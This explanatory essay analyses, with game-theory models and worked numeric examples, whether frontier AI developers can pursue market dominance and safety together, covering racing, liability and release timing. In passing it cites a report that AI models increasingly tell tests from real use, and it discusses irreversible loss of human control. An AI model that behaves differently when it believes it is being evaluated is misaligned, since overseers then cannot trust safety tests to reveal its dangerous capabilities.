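# Can an AI developer rationally pursue market dominance and safety at the same time?

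## What does it mean to pursue dominance and safety together?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, commonly say they want both to lead their market and to reduce the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Whether one company can sensibly pursue both depends on what safety work costs, who suffers when it fails, and what rivals do. This is a question for economics and game theory as much as for AI safety.

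Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, openly states both aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's strategy as trying to show that a developer can "build carefully and succeed commercially". Two months later Anthropic went public and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on the day of the listing Amodei called the pull between safety and advancement one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

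OpenAI has a less steady record. In its 2018 Charter, it said that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that it feared a race without time for safety precautions. Fortune (2026) found that the company had since removed every reference to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. But OpenAI still maintains, in a separate statement of its approach, that powerful systems must remain safe and subject to human control.

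### Profit, lead and dominance

Market dominance is a lasting lead in market share or capability that lets a firm earn more than its rivals and shape terms for others. A profitable year doesn't make a firm dominant, and neither does a lead over the next developer in capability or time, which a rival's next release can erase.

First-mover advantage, the extra share or profit that a firm keeps because it released first, turns a lead into dominance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists its usual sources as early market share, access to the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards. A developer that delays a release by three months could lose its position for good if these sources are strong, but loses only roughly three months of extra sales if they are weak.

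There is some reason to doubt that they are overwhelming in AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a rival from nothing. Five years later, Karpf (2026) judges that Anthropic is winning the race, in a piece critical of Amodei titled *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* One case isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the idea that whoever is ahead today keeps the market.

### Everyday safety and catastrophic risk

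"Safety" covers two things that a business has very different reasons to care about. One is product safety, which concerns everyday errors, leaks and abuse. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites several such risks from Anthropic's share prospectus: harm to children, effects on users' mental health, and the possible need to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". Much of the damage from these failures falls on the developer, because customers notice them, complain, leave and sometimes sue.

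Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so large that it falls mostly on people outside the firm and nobody can compensate them for it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors in the same prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Economists would call most of that risk an externality, which is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and does not enter the firm's profit. Bankruptcy limits how much the developer itself can lose, however many people its product harms.

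Everyday errors are also easier to see than catastrophic risk. Customers meet errors every day and can compare suppliers on them, but they can't do the same for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Even the developer may see little of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability and loss of control as separate subjects, and it reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

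Some safety measures can reduce both everyday harms and the risk of disaster. A filter against misuse, for example, may stop both a petty fraudster and someone trying to build a biological weapon, even if the firm installed it for commercial reasons. But evidence that buyers pay for fewer errors does not show that they pay for a lower chance of disaster.

### Three senses of "jointly rational"

Two aims are jointly rational when a plan that serves both is at least as good, by the chooser's own goals, as any plan that drops one. This leaves open who is choosing and whether rivals stand still, so the phrase can carry three different claims:

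- *Rational for the firm*: the plan is the best one for a single developer, taking its rivals' present behaviour as fixed.
- *Rational in equilibrium*: the plan is still the best one after the rivals have responded. The standard notion here is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.
- *Rational for society*: the plan does best once the count includes everyone's gains and losses, outsiders' among them.

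A game with two players and two options each shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that developers A and B are about to release similar models. Each can test briefly, which catches the everyday faults that customers would notice, or test fully, which takes months longer but also lowers catastrophic risk. A firm that skipped testing would drive its customers away and earn only 20, whatever its rival did. All the numbers are invented.

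| Outcome | A's profit | B's profit | Expected loss to outsiders | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 60 | 60 | 10 | 110 |
| A tests briefly, B fully | 75 | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| A tests fully, B briefly | 30 | 75 | 50 | 55 |
| Both test briefly | 50 | 50 | 90 | 10 |

When both firms test fully, A's profit is 60. If A then switches to brief tests and releases early, its profit rises to 75. A hasn't abandoned safety, since its product works and its customers are content. It also does far better than it would with no tests. It is therefore rational for A to lead the market with a decently safe product.

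But B now earns 30 and can earn 50 by testing briefly too, so it does. A's profit drops to 50. A would earn only 30 if it alone went back to full tests, so it keeps testing briefly, and the two firms are in a Nash equilibrium. This is the worst result in the table for society, with a total of 10, down from 110 at the start. By their own standards, both firms pursued market share and safety together at every step.

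Two failures produce that result. One is a race to the bottom, in which rivals each cut safety to keep up and all end up worse off than if none had. Here both firms fall from 60 to 50, and both would gladly sign an agreement to go back. The other is the externality, which would remain even if the last row were changed so that each firm earned 65 when both test briefly. Society's total would then be 40, still far below 110, but both firms would earn more than 60 and have no commercial reason to sign such an agreement.

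*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the real contest in much this form. In its account, each actor chooses between restraint and acceleration and does better by accelerating, on the assumption that the first to reach advanced capabilities may capture the whole market. NPR reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the rivalry a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and "a bad thing". A participant can complain like this without contradiction, because in such an equilibrium each party can dislike the outcome and still lose by being the only one to change course.

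Whether the firms are stuck in such a game depends on how much of the risk they bear themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game in which a player who always takes the unsafe option runs a private risk of losing everything it would have earned. When that risk is below about 0.515, the only equilibrium between players who stick to one option is for both to be unsafe. Above about 0.921, the only one is for both to be safe. In between, either outcome is stable, and each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The upper threshold is high because a lone safe player earns only 5.4, while two safe players earn 59 each. The game is stylised, so these figures are a poor guide to real odds, but the middle range matters because a firm there that trusts its rival to be careful has a selfish reason to be careful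 too.

### Safety as an end and as a means

The profits in the table leave out what a developer might want besides money. A firm can value safety for itself, or only as a means to profit, because unsafe products lose customers and attract lawsuits. As long as safer products sell better, an outsider can't tell the two kinds of firm apart by their behavior. When extra safety costs more than the firm can recover through sales, lower insurance premiums or avoided legal costs, only the first kind has a reason to pay for it.

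Anthropic's legal form allows the first kind. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against both its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This duty permits directors to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions reduce profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company.

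A firm's sacrifices are better evidence than its speeches that it values safety for its own sake. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes sacrifices near-term gains to do the right thing and adds that at other times it doesn't. Even a real sacrifice is ambiguous evidence, since giving up revenue this year may build a reputation that earns money later.

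A call for the whole industry to slow down is even weaker evidence. In September 2026, Amodei called for *pacing*, which means advancing capability no faster than safety work allows. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company is in the lead. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its place, so a leader with purely commercial motives might make the same call.

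### A test for a single decision

Most real decisions are narrower than a choice between dominance and safety. A developer has a model nearly ready and must decide whether to hold it back for another round of tests. Five quantities describe the choice:

- *q*, the chance of a catastrophe;
- *w*, the chance that the firm wins the market;
- *V*, the value to the firm of winning;
- *v*, the value to it of coming second;
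- *L*, the further loss that the firm counts if a catastrophe happens.

If there is no catastrophe, the firm gets *v* for certain and the extra *V* − *v* with probability *w*. If there is one, it gets neither and also suffers *L*. Its expected payoff is therefore

(1 − *q*)[*v* + *w*(*V* − *v*)] − *qL*.

In an example with invented numbers, a delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.08 but also cuts the chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.45. Winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. With *L* = 0, releasing now has an expected value of 0.90 × 60 = 54, while delaying has an expected value of 0.92 × 56, or about 51.5, so the firm releases now. The table adds two variations, each changing one number.

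| | Release now | Delay | Better for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 20, *L* = 0 | 54 | 51.5 | Release |
| *v* = 20, *L* = 200 | 34 | 35.5 | Delay |
| *v* = 80, *L* = 0 | 81 | 81.9 | Delay |

The arithmetic behind all three rows is the same. Delay pays when

(fall in *q*) × (expected prize + *L*) > (chance of no catastrophe after the delay) × (fall in *w*) × (*V* − *v*),

where the expected prize is the term in square brackets before the delay. On the left is what the firm saves by making a catastrophe less likely, and on the right what it gives up by making victory less likely. In the first row the left side is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.92 × 0.05 × 80 = 3.68. To tip the balance, *L* would have to exceed 124. Alternatively, with *L* still at zero, the value of second place would have to exceed about 64. So the choice turns on how much harm the firm counts and how much it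 loses by coming second.

Even at *L* = 0, the firm has a reason to avoid disaster, because a catastrophe destroys the prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this kind of loss in a two-firm race, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If *L* is above zero, part of it can be liability, the share of the harm that courts or regulators can make the firm pay for. The rest is the weight the firm's owners and managers put on other people's losses, apart from any effect on the firm. This weight distinguishes a firm that values safety as an end in itself from one that doesn't.

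Suppose that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 5,000 to outsiders on the same scale. Cutting its probability by 0.02 is then worth 100 to them, but it would leave the firm in the first row about 2.5 worse off, so the firm still releases. Most of what the firm fears losing is market share that would pass to its rival, which is no loss to society if the rival is equally careful. Society does, however, lose the benefits that users miss while they wait.

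The value of second place, *v*, depends partly on what a firm believes about its market. It is high if customers buy from several suppliers and low if the winner takes everything. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. A firm that believes this will set *v* low, and the test will then make delay look like a large loss even if the firm's managers care a good deal about safety.

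Nobody can measure *q* to two decimal places, and the formula also assumes that the firm can change it. Amodei (2026) insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. That is plausible for the industry as a whole, but whether one firm can change *q* depends on the others. Suppose that a rival will release an equally dangerous model whatever this firm does, so that a delay leaves *q* at 0.10 and only lowers *w*. Then delaying reduces the payoff even for the firm with *L* = 200, from 34 to 30.4. The size of *L* makes no difference here, because the firm faces the same expected loss either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a strong version of this result for a catastrophe that strikes all players equally. The size of the catastrophe cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so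 it does not deter them from racing.

This makes a firm's refusal to slow down unilaterally hard to interpret. A firm with *L* = 0 would refuse, and so would a firm that cared deeply about the harm but believed that its own restraint would not reduce it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants most of the measures to apply across the industry. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise at the listing to take "as long as is necessary".

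## When does profit lead a developer to release too early?

A developer can release a dangerous model too soon even if it has no rival. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a single firm first and then adds a competitor, which separates the damage caused by competition from the damage that would happen without it. The paper is theoretical and has no data on actual releases. The examples below apply its formulas to invented numbers.

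### One firm without a rival

The firm owns a technology that is unsafe with probability *q*. If the technology is safe, releasing it earns the firm a profit *B* and gives customers a surplus *C*, the value they get beyond the price they pay. If it is unsafe, releasing it causes a catastrophe that costs society *D*. The firm is liable for only *L* of that, which it pays to the victims, so society's total loss is *D* whatever *L* is.

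In the simplest version the firm has one chance to release and no chance to test. It gains on average if

(1 − *q*)*B* > *qL*,

while society gains on average if

(1 − *q*)(*B* + *C*) > *qD*.

The firm therefore accepts odds of disaster, *q*/(1 − *q*), of up to *B*/*L*, while society should accept odds of up to (*B* + *C*)/*D*. These limits coincide only when *D*/*L* = (*B* + *C*)/*B*. Subtracting 1 from each side gives

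(*D* − *L*)/*L* = *C*/*B*.

The left side is the share of the harm it causes that the firm doesn't pay for, and the right side is the share of the benefit it creates that the firm doesn't collect. So a firm that ignores nine-tenths of the harm still decides correctly if it also ignores nine-tenths of the benefit.

Suppose that the harm is 1,000, the liability 100 and the profit 10.

| Consumer surplus | Firm releases if the risk is below | Society gains if the risk is below | Result |
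|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9.1% | 9.1% | Agreement |
| 30 | 9.1% | 3.8% | Firm releases too early |
| 190 | 9.1% | 16.7% | Firm is too cautious |

With a surplus of 30 and a risk of 6%, the firm expects to gain 3.4 from a release that leaves society with an expected loss of 22.4. A liability of 250 would remove the firm's incentive to release. Making it liable for the full 1,000 would make it too cautious, because it would refuse any risk above about 1%, including some worth taking.

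The firm in this example is already a monopolist, so it can delay release without losing customers, yet with a surplus of 30 it still releases too early. Dominance can even make the problem worse. Suppose the firm in the first row raises its prices, so that 15 of the 90 in consumer surplus becomes profit. The total benefit is still 100 and society's limit stays at 9.1%, but the firm's own limit rises to 20% because the same gamble now earns it more. (This ignores customers who stop buying at the higher price.) A richer firm may also have more to lose, which would lower its limit, but only up to a point.

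### When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

Bankruptcy caps what a firm can lose, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may spend too little on making it safe, because the utility can lose only $100 million. In Shavell's model, when injurers are liable for all the harm they cause, however careful they were, those with very few assets take no care, and above that level care increases with assets.

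The problem can affect large companies too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies it to frontier AI and cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the effect.

In the ratio, therefore, *L* is the smaller of what the firm legally has to pay and what it is worth. If the firm in the table is worth 100, nobody can collect the 250 that would correct its timing when the consumer surplus is 30. Once the harm exceeds the firm's worth, further harm lowers what society should accept but doesn't change what the firm accepts. If the harm in the first row, where the two limits agreed, rises from 1,000 to 10,000, society's limit falls to about 1% while the firm's stays at 9.1%. External harm is then 99 times liability, so the firm's timing would be right only if consumer surplus were 990 instead of 90.

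Choi and colleagues recommend that liability rise with the potential harm, but this works only while the firm can pay. Shavell offers partial remedies. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, which makes care worthwhile even for a firm that couldn't cover the full harm. But a court would have to know what proper care is, which is hard when the technology's own makers don't fully understand it. Lawmakers could also require insurance, extend liability to parent companies, or demand a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) finds that an asset requirement reduces excessive risky activity, but he notes in an earlier paper that it also shuts out firms that could have paid for the harm they cause on average.

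After the largest disasters, there may be no one left to sue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* accepts this but argues that liability still deters developers in advance. The same flaw could cause a small disaster or one that nobody survives, and a developer can't know which, so fear of paying for the small one makes it careful about both. This is a fair argument for some deterrence, but it doesn't remove the limit on what a firm can pay, and the paper calls for liability of twice the cost of the catastrophe.

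### Release as an experiment

Choi and colleagues then give the firm two periods. It can release the technology in the first, or spend the first testing it and release it in the second. The tests never flag a safe technology, and they detect an unsafe one with a fixed probability. Releasing early also reveals whether the technology is safe, because in the model an unsafe technology always causes its catastrophe in the period of release. The firm then withdraws it, and the harm stops.

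In a two-period example, a firm earns 10 per period if its technology is safe and is liable for 100 if it releases an unsafe system. The risk that the technology is unsafe is 10%, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, and both periods count equally. If the firm releases in the first period, it expects to lose 1 in that period, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. By the second period it knows whether the technology is safe and sells only if it is, so it expects to earn 9, for a total of 8. If it tests first, it earns nothing in the first period and expects 9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 7 in the second. The firm therefore skips the tests, even though it expects a loss in the first period.

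Releasing early isn't necessarily reckless. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that faster adoption is generally better when regulators learn about harms from real-world use, because the harms come to light sooner. In the two-period model, too, society sometimes benefits from an early release, and the same ratio as before determines whether the most profitable timing for the firm is also the best for society.

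When the ratio is off, the firm releases too readily both before testing and after a clean test. With harm of 1,000 and a consumer surplus of 30, it releases without testing at risks of up to 11%, while society would want tests at risks above about 5%. After a clean test, it releases at risks of up to 33%, while society would want no release above 17%. Better tests make waiting more attractive to both the firm and society, but neither would wait for the results of tests that catch fewer than half of unsafe systems.

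### The gain from entering first

Suppose a second, identical firm enters the market. If both release at once, they split the customers, and each earns half the profit or bears half the liability that a lone firm would. If only one releases in the first period and its technology proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other follows. Choi and colleagues attribute this first-mover advantage to user data, models that speed up work on the next model, and the cost of switching suppliers.

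With equal periods and perfect tests, the gain from entering first is

(chance that both technologies are safe) × (first mover's later share − ½) × *B*.

The chance that both systems are safe matters because a head start is valuable only if the rival eventually releases too, and a firm with perfect tests, if it waits for the results, never releases an unsafe technology. Developers build on similar methods, so their systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, and this correlation strengthens the incentive to release early. If each system has a 10% risk of being unsafe, the probability that both are safe is 81% when the risks are independent and 90% when they are perfectly correlated.

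Perfect tests also remove any need to learn from a release. At a risk of 10%, a release in the first period loses 1 on average, so the two firms together do best by waiting. A firm bears the whole loss if it releases alone and half if both release. If the gain from entering first exceeds 1, each firm releases whatever the other does. If the gain is below 0.5, both wait. Between 0.5 and 1, each firm does best by doing what the other does.

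| First mover's later share | Gain, independent risks | Gain, identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.41: both wait | 0.45: both wait |
| 60% | 0.81: either outcome | 0.90: either outcome |
| 62% | 0.97: either outcome | 1.08: both release |
| 70% | 1.62: both release | 1.80: both release |

In the row for 62%, correlation alone turns a situation where the firms might wait into a certain race to the bottom. The row for 60% is where fear of missing out comes in. With identical risks, the expected profits of firms A and B are these, with A's first:

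| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4.5, 4.5 | 3.6, 4.4 |
| A releases | 4.4, 3.6 | 4.0, 4.0 |

If A expects B to wait, A waits too, because its payoff is 4.5 from waiting and 4.4 from releasing. If A expects B to release, A also releases, because its payoff is 4.0 from releasing and 3.6 from waiting. Waiting together and releasing together are both Nash equilibria, but each firm is worse off when both release, and the public then faces a 10% chance of a catastrophe that the tests would have prevented.

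Even with the right level of liability, two firms may still race to release too early. With harm of 1,000 and a consumer surplus of 90, a liability of 100 is the amount that leads a single firm to release at the right time, but it may not do the same for two competing firms. Choi and colleagues therefore propose, in addition to liability, policies that shrink the first-mover advantage or make AI systems less alike, such as support for open models and wider access to computing power. Where these policies fall short, they see a case for regulating releases directly.

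### Waiting for the rival to experiment

Correlation can also have the opposite effect. If the technologies are identical and tests are imperfect, one firm can learn whether its own system is safe from the other's release, at no cost to itself. Suppose the risk is 13%, tests catch 75% of unsafe systems, and a first mover later keeps only 55% of the market.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
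| A waits | 1.5, 1.5 | 3.9, 0.5 |
| A releases | 0.5, 3.9 | 2.2, 2.2 |

Each firm now does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and earn 1.5, although they would earn 2.2 if both released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judged by the firms' joint profit. Whether the delay also hurts society depends on the consumer surplus. With harm of 1,000 and a surplus of 90, the delay leaves society worse off. With a surplus of 30, society is better off if the firms wait, and best off if neither ever releases.

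Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, low risk leads to a race to the bottom, higher risk leads to insufficient entry, and very high risk leads to no distortion, because neither firm would release in the first period even if the two coordinated. They calculated this for a liability equal to one period's profit, assuming that firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. They considered only risks above 50%, because with so little liability, a release at any lower risk is immediately profitable. At a risk of 60%, a race occurs only if a first mover would keep more than 75% of the market. At risks above about 73%, neither distortion occurs.

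The order of the three regimes is more useful than the percentages, because few developers would release a model they thought more likely than not to cause a catastrophe. If liability is ten times profit, as in the examples above, early release starts to lose money at a risk of 9.1% instead of 50%. Fear of missing out can also produce a race at risks where the paper otherwise finds insufficient entry, if firms settle on the worse equilibrium.

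### Catastrophes with no way back

Much of this depends on a firm's ability to withdraw an unsafe technology after one period. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty product, but not for the irreversible loss of human control over AI considered in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Choi and colleagues note that if a firm can't withdraw its technology, early release loses all its value as an experiment.

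Repeated harm does not make a firm more careful if the first catastrophe would take everything it has. The single firm with a 10% risk and tests that catch 80% of unsafe systems expected 8 from releasing and 7 from testing. If an unsafe technology does the same harm again in the second period and the firm pays 100 each time, early release has an expected value of −2, so the firm tests. But if the firm is worth only 100, it has nothing left to pay for the second catastrophe. Early release is worth 8 again, so the firm releases. For society, with harm of 1,000 per period and a consumer surplus of 90, testing is worth 70 and early release −20. In a separate working paper, Gans finds that liability after the fact outperforms restrictions in advance in many scenarios, but that finding is hard to rely on here because the firm cannot pay for all the harm.

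The two-period structure causes a different problem, because it treats a technology as proven safe after a single period without a catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* instead uses a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% a month means a probability of about 11% over a year. Suppose that one model in ten carries this hazard and the rest carry none. After a year without a catastrophe, the chance that a given model is dangerous has fallen only from 10% to 9%. In this case, a firm learns very little about safety from releasing early or from watching a rival do so.

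The two-period model also leaves out gradual release. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that gradual adoption is best when society learns about risks over time. This limits harms that grow with the number of users, though it would help less if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe. Waiting also carries risks. In the two-period model, a firm that is still testing endangers nobody, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* counts training a stronger model as a separate hazard.

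Tests can still be informative when the harm is permanent, and a good test may be worth more then because there is no second chance. But developers may not have good tests. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If tests reveal nothing and a firm can't withdraw its technology, the firm learns nothing by waiting in this model, and its choice reduces to the one-period comparison.

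Permanent harm also changes the contest between two firms. Letting a rival experiment is attractive only if the firm that waits survives the rival's failure. Suppose that in the last example a catastrophe ruins both firms, whichever of them caused it. The loss then cancels out when A compares releasing with waiting, as it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If B releases, A expects a profit of 8.7 from joining in and 3.9 from waiting. A no longer has an incentive to hold back, but it still gains from entering first.

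The ratio of external harm to liability holds up better because it doesn't depend on a second period, a test or a withdrawal. For a permanent catastrophe, it strongly suggests that firms will release too early, since the harm could be many times what any firm is worth. But it can't account for time spent making a technology safer. The firms in Choi and colleagues' model choose only when to release, and a delay can reveal a flaw but not repair it.

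## How much safety can a developer in a race afford?

Making a technology safer takes time and computing power that a developer could use to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off in a few lines of algebra, and much of the later work on AI races starts from that model.

### Safety paid for in speed

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's safety level matters. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with *e* = 1 considers it as bad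 as a disaster.

Enmity need not involve any hostility. For the firm in the test for a single decision, with its values *V* for winning and *v* for coming second and its further loss *L* from a catastrophe, enmity is

*e* = (*V* − *v*)/(*V* + *L*).

With *V* = 100, *v* = 20 and *L* = 0, this is 0.8. Raising the value of second place, *v*, to 80 lowers it to 0.2. Keeping *v* at 20 and raising the loss, *L*, to 200 lowers it to 0.27.

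Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. A large μ means that ability decides the race, and a small μ means that cutting corners does. There are *n* teams, all equally safe, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ.
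- Its AI is more likely to fail if it does win, which costs it ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and it rises to 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and a team pays for its own carelessness only if it wins.

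This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, because each of the two teams expects a payoff of 0.25 but would expect 0.5 if both were fully safe.

### What a lead buys

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the race is between the leader and the next team. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so the most it can expect from winning is *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore gives way as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which means

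*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader has no reason to choose less safety than this, since it wins anyway and would lose the prize in a disaster. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 at *e* = 1 and 0.6 at *e* = 0.5.

This is the formal basis for the claim that a lead lets a developer be safer, and it also limits how safe the developer can be. At *e* = 1, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, because the follower would give up all of its own safety to win. At *e* = 0.5, it can be twice the lead, because the follower won't go that far. The follower could overtake with a safety level of 0.3, but its expected utility would then be 0.3, no higher than if it let the leader win. In either case, a leader that is only just ahead must give up almost all safety to stay ahead.

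Every team in the model has the same *e*, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The level of safety a leader can maintain therefore depends on its rival's attitude to outside harm, not its own. For example, if a follower with *V* = 100 and *v* = 20 ignores outside harm, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of about 0.38. If the follower counts that harm as a loss of 200, the same lead allows full safety.

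The danger also depends on what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when the teams don't know where they stand. Two closely matched teams have less reason to cut corners on safety if they don't know how close they are. But this comparison assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a two-state version of the model, so that the weaker side sometimes wins. Public information is then less risky than private information unless small leads decide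 the race, because rivals who discover a wide gap between them compete less.

There is weak evidence that people behave as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. In an unplanned analysis, they found that participants chose unsafe development less often when they were ahead and more often when they were behind. The effect of being ahead applies when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, and it is statistically significant only when the analysis includes each participant's first move. A more robust result is that participants tended to choose unsafe development after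 their opponent had done so.

A lead might also provoke a desperate rival into taking risks. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competing states, a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, but a highly hostile one may gamble by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because the leader always wins. Their model is also static, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond.

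### Sharing the prize

The leader's safety is Δ/*e*, so it can be safer if losing becomes less painful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyzes a promise by developers to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes.

Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let a donation be worth 1 − *d* to a firm for each unit that it could have kept. A successful winner then gets 1 − τ*d* instead of 1. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − τ)*e*, since winner and loser value the donated part equally. Relative to the smaller prize, enmity becomes

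*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

In one example, a leader has a lead of 0.3, *e* = 1, and firms value donated money at 60% of money they keep, so *d* = 0.4. A promise to give away half the prize lowers enmity to 0.625 and lets the leader raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Success is then worth only 0.8 to the leader, but it is more likely, so the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.38. Giving away about 80% of the prize lets the leader choose full safety and raises its expected payoff to 0.68.

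The leader gains so much because the race was so dangerous to begin with. A leader that can already be fully safe only loses by giving money away. The result also depends on how much firms care about the causes they support. If *d* exceeds about 0.77, no pledge makes the leader in this example better off. It's doubtful that shareholders would value donated profits even a quarter as much as their own.

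In the model, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs it, which protects a firm from being the only one to give its prize away. Signatories must also trust the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a large windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt any attempt to enforce the pledge.

### A race measured in months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in months and shares of computing power, instead of using a safety level such as 0.3, which doesn't correspond to any amount of time or money. Three firms pass through a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm decides how much of its compute to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers.

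More capable systems are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A firm that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage, although it also spends longer there. A catastrophe at any of the three firms destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each firm has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B*. A firm that is a year ahead of both rivals wins the prize with a probability of 55%, compared with 33% if all three are level.

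When the firms race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that binds all three firms to the research share with the highest joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance is about 6%. This rule ignores outsiders' losses. By Gan's payoff formula, each firm would expect about 3.3 times as much under the rule than when racing, so racing is against the firms' own interests.

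To see why they race anyway, suppose the three firms are considering one more month of delay, which would reduce total hazard over the takeoff by *H* if they all delayed. If they decide together, one of them still wins the prize, and the only loss is that it comes a month later. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, they therefore delay if *H* exceeds 0.25%.

A firm that delays alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together, or *H*/3. Waiting still lowers its expected payoff by the full 0.25%, and giving its rivals a head start lowers it by a further 2.5%. The firm therefore delays only if *H*/3 exceeds 2.75%, or *H* exceeds about 8.3%. If a month of delay by everyone would lower the hazard by 3%, each firm would refuse to delay alone even though all three would agree to delay together.

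The general condition for one of *N* firms to accept the delay is

*H* > *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves a firm's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The calculation above uses *N* = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5.

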